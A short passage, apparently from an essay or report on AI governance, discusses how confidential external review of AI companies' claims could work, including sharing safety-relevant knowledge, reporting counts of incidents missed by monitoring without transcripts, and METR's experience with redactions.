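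Confidential review therefore helps most with claims that the public cannot check. It does less to prevent repeated work, because reviewers cannot pass on what they learn about methods. Sandhaus and colleagues suggest that self-driving car companies share knowledge essential for safety and keep the details of their designs private, a division that could be adapted to AI. An AI company could report the number and kinds of incidents its monitoring missed without publishing the transcripts. Separating the two would be harder for research that speeds up AI itself. METR found that even describing some of Anthropic's redactions clearly would have revealed what the company wanted to protect.
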